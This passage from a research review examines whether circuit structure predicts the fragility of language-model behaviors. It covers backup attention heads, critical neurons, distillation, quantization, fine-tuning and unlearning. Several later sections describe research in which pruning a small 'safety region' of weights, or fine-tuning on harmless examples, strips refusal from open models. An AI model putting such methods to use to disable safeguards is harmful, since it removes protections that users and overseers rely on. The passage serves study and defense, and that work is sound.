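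Measuring faithfulness did not reveal the backup heads. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the full 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform equally well after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their circuit did well when they removed random heads or all heads of one type, but their long manual analysis had not captured everything the model does when damaged. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

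The IOI results cover one task in one small model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They started from each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, not counting its influence on later components. If the outputs of later components don't change, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

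By this measure, the models partly repaired the loss of many heads, especially in later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect was almost useless for predicting how ablation would affect a given token.

Backup heads account for only part of this repair. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rescaling adds 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. MLP neurons that normally cancel part of earlier components' output also contribute, and different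 neurons do this on different prompts. Counting the alternative routes in a circuit would miss both effects.

### Why single ablations miss backups

Ablating components one at a time can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. Suppose a toy model outputs the larger of two numbers, 3 from a primary component P and 2 from a backup B. A third component, N, also has an activity of 2 but does not affect the output. Ablating either B or N leaves the output at 3, and both have a gradient of zero because a small change in either makes no difference. No score based only on a component's own activity, gradient and single-ablation effect can tell B from N, however it combines them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such cases exist.

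The two components differ only once P is gone. The output is then 2, and ablating B takes it to 0, while ablating N leaves it at 2. Conditional co-ablation applies this test to every head. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, in this case the three name movers, and then computes for every other head u

score(u) = E(change from ablating u after removing S) − E(change from ablating u in the intact model)

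E is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. In the toy model, B scores 2² − 0 = 4 and N scores 0. The subtraction keeps heads that are equally important with and without S from being counted as backups.

The method also takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so the method needs 284 evaluations, two for each head and two shared. Testing each head with one name mover at a time would take more evaluations and would miss any backup head that acts only when all three name movers are removed.

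Gong and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Single ablations reached 0.60, the best score from the intact model reached 0.67, and conditional co-ablation reached 0.94. As a control, they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The AUC fell to 0.40, so damage alone does not reveal these backups.

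The comparison is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then had the most influence. A method that removes the same heads therefore has an advantage in recovering that list over any score from the intact model.

A second experiment by Gong and colleagues does not depend on the list. Removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. That is about twice the share Wang and colleagues reported, so even this well-known result depends on the experimental setup. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

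The method works less well beyond the name movers. In eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank agreement across the twelve was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The score also does not yet predict fragility. A researcher must already know the primary components and remove them to find the backups, and Gong and colleagues did not test whether behaviors with more backup survive other kinds of damage better.

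### Concentration in two model families

Venkatesh found that whether removing one head destroys a circuit depends on the model family. If backups are common, circuits should be hard to destroy this way. He compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on IOI, copying from repeated sequences, and recalling facts, and counted the ablations needed to destroy 80% of each behavior. For IOI, one ablation was enough in every Qwen model, while the Pythia models needed two to five. In the two smaller Qwen models, that single ablation made the model prefer the wrong name.

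Venkatesh attributes the difference to attention design. In Pythia, every attention head computes its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to match tokens and copy information from them. In Qwen2.5, six or seven query heads share one set of keys and values, so ablating that set disables all of them.

But this also means that one ablation is not the same unit in the two families. Counting the query heads that each ablation disables changes the picture for IOI:

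| Model | Query heads in the model | Ablations for 80% damage | Query heads disabled | Share of all query heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 7 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 7 | 0.9% |

By this count, IOI is more concentrated in the two larger Pythia models than in any of the Qwen models. For copying, the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 ablations, while the Qwen models needed two to six. However, six ablations in Qwen could disable as many as 42 query heads.

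The difference is clearer for facts. On facts that every model in a family could recall, recall failed after 50 to 135 head ablations in Pythia and after one in Qwen. The figure of 135 comes from the smallest Pythia model, which has only 144 heads, so almost all of them had to be ablated. The measure is still unstable. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared facts but only four on the larger and harder set of facts that this model could recall. For the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh reports one ablation in one place and eight in another.

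It is also unclear whether the Qwen results concern individual behaviors. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head for IOI is in the first layer and shares its keys and values with the most important head for facts. Disabling attention that early may disrupt almost anything the model does. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that not every head is vital, but a better control would disable the first-layer heads and test an unrelated task.

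Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design. Using his count of ablations to predict ablation damage is circular. The count might predict how well the behavior survives removing heads at random or compressing the model, but Venkatesh did not test that.

### Hub neurons and critical neurons

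Research on centrality avoids some of this circularity because researchers can identify hubs without removing anything. However, this research, like the four studies that follow, mostly concerns the whole model.

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a graph of the neurons in one layer. They linked two neurons strongly if their activity rose and fell together as the model read a text, and called the neurons with the strongest overall connections hubs. Unlike a hub in a circuit, a hub in this graph need not pass information to the neurons it is linked to, because the links are correlations.

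They then set 1% of the neurons in the middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. In the largest model, 1% is about 51 of 5,120 neurons. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. In all five models, removing the hubs lowered accuracy more than removing the most active neurons did. The drop from removing the hubs was 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest.

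These figures are probably relative losses, not percentage points. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that started at 80% and lost 69.8% of that would score 24%.

This is a real forecast because Zheng and colleagues chose the hubs from the intact model's activity and compared removing them with removing neurons chosen in two other ways. The contrast between random and targeted removal also matches what Albert and colleagues found in scale-free networks. The opposite experiment, removing the neurons with the weakest connections, worked too. In the 1.5B model, removing the weakest 10% lowered accuracy by only 2.86%. With 25% removed, the model still scored over 51%, compared with 30% when a standard pruning method called Wanda chose the neurons.

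However, the hubs can't explain differences between behaviors. In the two models the researchers checked, nearly 40 of the 50 strongest hubs remained hubs on every text. Such a stable set of neurons may show what the model as a whole depends on, but it gives almost no reason to expect refusal, for example, to fail before arithmetic.

Removing even fewer neurons can break a model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found between 3 and 45 critical neurons in each of 21 models. They measured damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Setting three neurons to zero raised perplexity from 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B and from 10 to about 22,000 in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The mildest case was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5,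 where removing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7 to 101.

Qin and colleagues added noise to a model's input and ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed. They then removed neurons from the top of the list until perplexity on a 30-token text had risen at least tenfold. The test is partly circular, because this stopping rule guaranteed some damage. But the ranking did not come from removal, and the damage extended to large collections of other text. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activity or gradient instead did far less damage. Sensitivity to noise therefore predicted fairly well which neurons the model could not do without.

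The critical neurons also matter only as a group. Llama-3.2-1B has four of them and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one raises perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raises it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raises it to 1.6 million. Testing one neuron at a time would make all four look unimportant, just as single ablations miss the backup heads in IOI.

### Attention heads with related activity

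Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied the information that pairs of attention heads carry. Information is redundant if either head provides it alone, and synergistic if it appears only when both are considered together. The researchers recorded the strength of each head's output while the model generated 100 tokens, then ranked heads by how synergistic their pairings were relative to how redundant. Two heads can be redundant in this sense without either being able to serve as a backup for the other.

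Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered scores on a set of math problems more than adding it to random heads, while adding it to the most redundant heads lowered them least. The ranking came from intact models, so the test isn't circular. But the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from all layers, so the results could reflect the importance of middle layers rather than synergy. Comparing heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

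In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used structure to decide which parts of a model to keep. They linked attention heads with similar activity and divided the resulting graph into communities. The graphs had a small-world structure, in which a head's neighbors tend to be linked to each other and short paths connect the whole graph. Models with more of this structure did better on reasoning problems.

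Huang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads, as measured by gradients, had links concentrated in a few communities, compared with 37% of the rest. If hubs mattered because they hold a network together, the most important heads should connect different communities instead. The result fits the modular explanation of essential proteins in yeast better.

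They then pruned six models, removing fewer weights from heads with this pattern and from the layers where such heads were common. When they removed half the weights in Llama-3-8B with Wanda, perplexity was 11.9 if every part lost the same share, 11.1 with the best competing way of distributing the cuts, and 10.1 when the structural scores determined the distribution.

Most of this benefit came from choosing how much to cut from each layer. When Huang and colleagues removed 70% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 71.1 with equal cuts and 52.6 with their full method. It was 58.3 with only the layer scores and 97.6 with only the head scores, which is worse than with equal cuts. The position of individual heads in the graph therefore helped only when combined with the layer scores.

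### Which circuits survived distillation

Compression is a fairer test than ablation in one respect, because developers don't usually decide what to compress based on the circuit for a particular behavior. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 small with its six-layer distilled version, DistilGPT-2.

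The researchers tested IOI and a behavior called greater-than, in which the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Accuracy on greater-than fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%, but accuracy on IOI fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, well below the 50% that guessing between two names would give. The small model picks the wrong name more often than the right one, perhaps because the wrong name appears twice in the sentence, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

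The eight known backup heads for IOI did not preserve the behavior. All the name movers and their backups are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, so halving the number of layers can affect them together. This is the theoretical problem with parallel circuits, that they can share failures.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its crucial steps fit within the smaller model's depth. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on two circuits. The location of the important heads doesn't distinguish the two circuits, because both behaviors depend on heads in layers 9 to 11. Circuit length might distinguish them, since the IOI circuit has more steps. But its longest chain of heads has four steps, which could in principle fit into six layers.

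Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 behaves almost exactly like the GPT-2 head that compares the two years (layer 9, head 1). They conclude that DistilGPT-2 moved this mechanism to an earlier layer. However, the head may be a copy that survived training, because DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2. The two heads have the same number, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka also pair those two layers when they compare the models.

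If the copied layers followed that pairing, the small model also started with two of the three name movers, which are in layer 9 too. IOI may have failed because other steps in its chain were in layers that weren't copied. To test the depth explanation, researchers would need to measure the depth of many circuits, predict which will survive, and then distill the model in several ways.

### Two ways quantization fails

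Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects a model's recall of facts, such as the capital of a country. At 16 bits, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer for 7,777 facts. At 4 bits, it got 2,116 of them (27%) wrong, while three other models got about 12% of theirs wrong. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero.

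The researchers argue that 2-bit failure is a different kind of failure from 4-bit failure, not just a more severe one. At 4 bits, the right answer usually still ranks near the top, but another word ranks higher. The circuit also still works. When the researchers copied the 16-bit model's activity at the subject of the sentence into the early layers of the 4-bit model, the right answer often became much more likely. They call the 4-bit failure signal degradation.

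When a model is quantized to 2 bits, the right answer falls thousands of places in the model's ranking, and inserting the correct activations at the subject doesn't help because later layers can't process them. In the MLPs, more than 30% of the values that switch neurons on or off have the wrong sign, and almost none of the most active neurons are the same as in the original model. Zhou and colleagues call this computation collapse. A circuit's structure might affect how well a behavior survives signal degradation, but alternative routes help little in computation collapse because the components along every route have stopped working.

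Protecting a small share of the weights repaired much of the damage from 4-bit compression. In Llama and Mistral, most of the harm came from the first few layers. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, recovered about two-thirds of the lost facts. In Qwen3 and Gemma-2, the damage built up evenly across layers, so the researchers instead protected weights with unusually extreme values, which recovered 40% of the lost facts in Qwen3 and 34% in Gemma-2. Amplifying the output of each model's most confident layer raised recovery to between 64% and 81% across the four models.

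These percentages may overstate the repair's benefit, because they include only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong and leave out any that the repair might have broken. The choice to protect early layers was also partly circular, since Zhou and colleagues had found those layers by quantizing them and measuring the loss on the same facts. They selected weights by layer or size, without using the circuit for recalling facts.

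At 2 bits, neither protecting weights nor adding a separate correction to the compressed model restored recall. When the researchers kept the early layers at 4 or 8 bits, the model's internal activity stayed close to the original's until the first 2-bit layer, where the similarity collapsed. They conclude that a model in this state needs retraining.

One of their results does predict which facts are fragile. They divided the facts that Llama knew at 16 bits into those that survived 4-bit quantization and those that did not. They then reduced the first layer to 2 bits and left the rest at 16. The model still recalled 65% of the facts that had survived at 4 bits but only 15% of those that had not. The two tests overlap, because 4-bit quantization also damages the first layer. A developer could also make this forecast without finding a circuit, by compressing the model once and recording its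 mistakes.

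## Forecasts checked against fine-tuning and unlearning

Many developers train a finished model further, but few delete its attention heads. Researchers have proposed structural scores for refusals and for memorized facts, and have compared some of these scores with the results of fine-tuning or unlearning.

### Sparse safety regions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early proposal of this kind. They looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but for little else, in two models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat. They scored each weight twice, once on refusals and once on answers to ordinary instructions. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero:

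importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

This is the same kind of estimate as edge attribution patching, applied to weights instead of edges. The safety region consists of the weights that rank high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Excluding the weights that rank high for both is necessary because many weights that matter for refusing also support language in general. Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores made the 7B model unsafe, but also cut its average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35.

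When Wei and colleagues removed the region they had isolated, which was less than 3% of the weights, the model answered nearly all harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. They also split each weight matrix into independent directions, called ranks, and found that removing about 2.5% of the ranks had a similar effect.

Wei and colleagues suggested that this sparsity might explain why fine-tuning weakens safety so easily, and that it could serve as a metric of brittleness. Their experiments showed that refusal depends on a small region in two models of one family, but did not test the metric. Testing it would require comparing many models with regions of different sizes to see whether those with smaller regions lose their refusals sooner. Wei and colleagues note that few strongly safety-trained models were public at the time.

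One of their experiments does test the explanation. If fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the safety region, freezing that region should preserve refusal. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores, then measured the share of harmful requests it answered.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
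|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing clearly helped only with ten fine-tuning examples. With 100, freezing two-thirds of the weights made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the size of the region is a poor predictor of fine-tuning's effects.

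The region is also hard to locate consistently. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) identified a region with each of ten sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in any. For the score described above, the result was between 0.28 and 0.46 across four models. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 once they subtracted the weights that matter for ordinary instructions. Ten random regions of this size would share almost no weights, so the method does find something real, but many of the weights it selects depend on which requests the researcher used. The region's size might be more stable than its membership, though researchers partly decide the size when they set the cutoff for an important weight.

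### Refusal compared with other abilities

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more fragile refusal is than other behaviors. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples. For comparison, they did the same to versions that had first learned to answer science questions or recall news articles.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
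|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, original model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Harmful requests answered, model with extra safety training | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Science questions answered correctly | 90.9% | 77.4% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| News recall score | 46.2 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Refusal suffered far more than either ability. This may be due to the training examples and the measures rather than how the model implements refusal. In the harmless examples, the model always does what the user asks, which works directly against refusing, but nothing in them contradicts the answers to the science questions. The measures also have different scales, and a small shift in the balance between refusing and complying can flip a whole answer.

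Guo and colleagues found a structural difference before fine-tuning. They estimated how sensitive each behavior was to weight changes in different directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. This fits the curvature account of Springer and colleagues, in which a behavior can collapse quickly if its sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. But the comparison covers only two behaviors, and they differ in many other ways.

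A forecast based on the absolute level of sensitivity would have overstated how much extra safety training protected refusal. The training lowered refusal's highest sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the share of harmful requests the Llama model answered from zero to 59.6%. Part of the reduction in sensitivity may come from how the researchers measured it. They estimated sensitivity from gradients on examples drawn from the safety training data, and a model that has already learned those responses will have small gradients on them.

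The refusal mechanism seems to have largely survived the fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and complying by copying the safe model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model. After training on just ten safety examples, the fine-tuned model again answered no harmful requests. They conclude that the model still represents the reasons to refuse, but that its last layers now favor complying. A score computed only from the refusal circuit would not measure how strongly those layers favor complying.

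The damage also depends on the new data and the training method. Guo and colleagues found that the original Llama model answered 52.7% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares two ways of teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's original circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Both runs started from the same circuits, so no score computed from those circuits could have predicted the difference.

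Some forecasts include the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites work in which signals measured before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the resulting model would be. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting a dataset's effect before training on it. In one test, training on harmless data with no safety topics raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%, and the method predicted 52.10%. For a dataset that included discussions of safety, the actual rate was 41.85% and the predicted rate was 47.25%. The method ranked the two datasets correctly, but its errors were larger than the changes it was predicting.

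### The Geometric Fragility Score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score that a developer can compute before fine-tuning and without knowing the new data. They give a model 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matched length, and record the residual stream at the last token in every layer. They do the same with the base model, the version that existed before safety and instruction training. The Geometric Fragility Score adds up one number per layer:

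GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d| × (1 − |cos θ|)

All three factors depend on a direction in the residual stream. In each layer, Lee and colleagues find the direction along which the trained model's activity varies most relative to the base model's.

The factor |d| measures how well that direction separates harmful from harmless requests. It is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

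The factor 1 − |cos θ| compares the direction with the refusal direction, which runs from the average activity on harmless requests to the average on harmful ones. Earlier research found that removing the refusal direction can stop a model from refusing. The factor is 0 when the two directions coincide, so the layer adds nothing to the score, and 1 when they are at right angles, so the separation counts in full.

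The factor ℓ/L is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers, so later layers count more. For example, a separation of 0.4 in layer 24 of 32, with a cosine of 0.25, adds 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.225. With a cosine of 0.75, it would add only 0.075.

A high score is supposed to indicate fragile refusals, but Lee and colleagues do not derive the formula from a theory of fine-tuning. It isn't obvious why a clear separation between harmful and harmless requests should make refusals easier to lose. The direction the score uses also often has little effect on refusal. When the researchers removed it from six models, the refusal rate fell clearly in only one, from 31% to 9%. Removing a different direction clearly reduced refusals in three of the others.

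Another limitation is that the score describes a direction in the residual stream, not a circuit. The residual stream combines the outputs of every earlier component, so the same direction could come from one attention head or fifty. Because the score includes no nodes, edges or ablation effects, even a perfect forecast would not show that a circuit's size, concentration or redundancy affects fragility.

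To test the score, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless examples and measured how many of 50 harmful requests each one answered. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. Five models were safe at the start, meaning they answered at most 10% of the requests.

| Model | GFS | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 150 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
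| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (not safe at start) | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (not safe at start) | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

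Gemma had the lowest score and was the only model that still refused any of the requests after 200 examples. It complied with 68% of them on average over three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%. But if the scores were unrelated to fragility, the lowest scorer among five safe models would still have the best outcome one time in five. The other four models all complied with 100% of the requests, so the experiment could not test whether the score ranks them correctly.

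Gemma's result also depends on the number of examples. It answered every harmful request after anywhere from 10 to 150 examples, then partly recovered at 200. If the experiment had stopped at 150, there would have been no difference to explain. Lee and colleagues ran Gemma only once at each smaller number of examples, so it is unclear whether the recovery is a real effect of more data.

The results after five examples are slightly more encouraging. Tulu, which had the highest score, answered 80% of the requests, while the other safe models answered at most 4%. The rank correlation between score and harm is about 0.56, but with five models, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance.

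The score is a sum over layers, so deeper models tend to score higher. Gemma scores lowest even though it has 42 layers, more than all but one of the other models. It is still lowest when each score is divided by the sum of the model's layer weights.

A more serious problem is that the measured outcome varies between studies. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 100 examples from Alpaca, the dataset that Lee and colleagues used. Their models answered 2.4% and 4.5% of harmful requests, compared with 100% in Lee and colleagues' study. The training settings, test requests and methods of judging answers all differed. The results for Llama differed even before fine-tuning, at 6.2% and 30%. Researchers need to agree on how to measure fragility under LoRA before a score can predict it.

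Researchers also used the score to rank 16 models without fine-tuning most of them. The four models with the highest scores were all trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model to refuse harmful requests, and found that it answered 67% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Their two Llama models with ordinary safety training answered 59.6% and 85.7%, so the DPO model did not stand out as more fragile. But they did not compute the score for these models.

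Lee and colleagues describe their result as an association at the endpoint of one experiment, not a calibrated forecast for other attacks, amounts of data or training methods. They tested only seven models, which differ in many ways. The study covers English prompts and open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and computing the score requires access to the matching base model. The researchers also caution that they haven't shown that a large cosine protects a model.

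### Circuit density and forgetting

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, tested measures of circuit shape on hundreds of behaviors. They trained four models on facts about 1,000 concepts, using invented names so that the facts could not have appeared in earlier training. They then trained the models on biographies of fictional people, which made the models forget some of the facts about the concepts. For each of 500 concepts, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit that preserved 70% of the model's performance. They measured forgetting by how much the logit of the right answer fell.

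In GPT-2 Large, denser circuits were associated with more forgetting (rank correlation 0.46). Three other measures had correlations about as strong: how unevenly centrality is spread among the nodes, how short the paths between nodes are, and how deep the circuit's densely connected core is. The same measures on random graphs had correlations close to zero. In the other three models, the correlation for density was between 0.39 and 0.42. Uneven centrality was less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.18 in both Llama models.

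These are the best-supported links between a circuit's shape and later damage from training, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. The denser circuits also lost more, which is surprising because Yao and colleagues interpret density as redundancy, which should protect a behavior.

A simpler explanation is that the model forgot some concepts more because it had learned them more strongly. In GPT-2 Large, density had almost the same correlation (0.45) with how much the logit rose when the model first learned the concept. Yao and colleagues report that the concepts this model learned more strongly were also those it forgot more, but they do not control for learning when they correlate density with forgetting. If the correlation between learning and forgetting were 0.8, controlling for learning would reduce the correlation between density and forgetting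 to about 0.19.

They used the score to choose which facts to repeat during later training. They trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts, then on the biographies, and mixed some of the earlier facts back in to limit forgetting. When they repeated the material for only 1% of the concepts, the model's accuracy on the earlier facts was 22.5% if they chose the concepts with the densest circuits, 15.2% if they chose those with the largest gradients, and 11.8% if they chose at random. Accuracy was 1.9% when they repeated nothing. Circuit density also gave the best result when they repeated 5%, 10% or 50%.

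This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the concepts before the second round of training and compared the score with alternatives. However, they left out the most relevant alternative, repeating the concepts the model had learned most strongly. That requires no circuit analysis, and it might work equally well if density mainly reflects how strongly the model learned a concept.

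How familiar an example was to the model before fine-tuning can also predict forgetting, without any circuit analysis. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers took a version of OLMo-2-7B that had already learned to follow instructions and trained it on chemistry data. Across 50,000 of the earlier instruction examples, the model forgot less about those that the base model had predicted well. Yao and colleagues found that strongly learned concepts lose more, but they studied facts that were all new to the model, whereas familiarity here came from the much longer original training.

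### Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty

Unlearning tests fragility more directly than ordinary fine-tuning because it deliberately targets the behavior. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which facts would be hardest to make a model forget. They mainly used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget details about invented authors. Its standard forget set has 400 samples.

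They first identify samples that are clearly easy or hard to forget by running an unlearning method and finding the samples with the highest and lowest loss afterward. High loss means the model no longer predicts the sample well, so the unlearning worked. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and keep only the samples that come up every time.

Next, they return to the original model and use EAP-IG to find one circuit for the easy samples and one for the hard samples. These are the two reference circuits. They then find a circuit for any sample they want to score and represent it as a list of ones and zeros, one for each edge, depending on whether the edge is in the circuit. They compare this list with each reference circuit. If s_E is the similarity to the easy circuit and s_H the similarity to the hard one, the sample's Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) is

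CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

A score of 0 means the sample's circuit is identical to the easy reference, and a score of 1 means it is identical to the hard one. A sample with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn.

Cheng and colleagues used the scores to assemble an easier and a harder forget set, then applied four unlearning methods to each. They measured success as 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the original text. The standard set averaged 57.8, the hard set 43.7, and the easy set 61.1. With every method, the hard set scored lower than the standard set, by 10.2 to 18.3 points, and the easy set scored higher, by 0.3 to 7.0 points. The researchers found a similar pattern when they made models forget users' film preferences.

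They also checked whether sample length could explain the result, since longer samples might produce different circuits, but the correlation between CUD and length was −0.02. The result did not depend much on the similarity formula either. With two other formulas, the hard set was 12.8 and 10.6 points below the standard set.

Their check for wording is less convincing. They listed the most common words and word pairs in the easy and hard samples and found no shared topic in either list. But most of the word pairs are authors' names, and the names mostly differ between the lists. The hard list includes Kalkidan Abera and Hina Ameen, while the easy list includes Hsiao Yun and Elvin Mammadov. Facts about some authors may be harder to erase than facts about others, and the circuits could reflect which author a question is about.

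Another possible explanation is that the model had learned the hard samples better before unlearning. Cheng and colleagues give a single score of 22.0 for the model before unlearning, not one for each set. If the hard set started with a lower score, some of the 14.1-point gap existed before unlearning.

The circuits for easy samples tended to share a small group of edges, mostly between MLPs in the early and middle layers. The edge from the layer 2 MLP to the layer 6 MLP appeared in 47% of easy circuits and 23% of hard ones. The circuits for hard samples used a wider variety of edges, and more of these were in later layers or led directly to the output. The edge from the layer 9 MLP to the logits appeared in 36% of hard circuits and 20% of easy ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can erase an easy sample by disrupting a few important edges, while erasing a hard sample requires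 coordinated changes in many places. However, these are only differences in frequency, and the researchers did not ablate the edges to test this explanation.

### Is the unlearning score a real forecast?

Cheng and colleagues describe CUD as a measure of difficulty before unlearning, but they had to run the unlearning method several times to build the reference circuits. A new sample's score depends on how much its circuit resembles those of samples with known outcomes. This is a legitimate way to make predictions, but it doesn't identify which structural property makes a fact hard to forget. A score based on circuit size or density could be calculated without known outcomes.

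If the hard set used to test the score includes samples that helped define the hard reference circuit, some of the 14.1 points are guaranteed. Cheng and colleagues don't report testing the score only on samples that weren't used to define the circuits. A stricter test would build the reference circuits from some authors and predict how hard it is to forget others, which would also address the concern about names.

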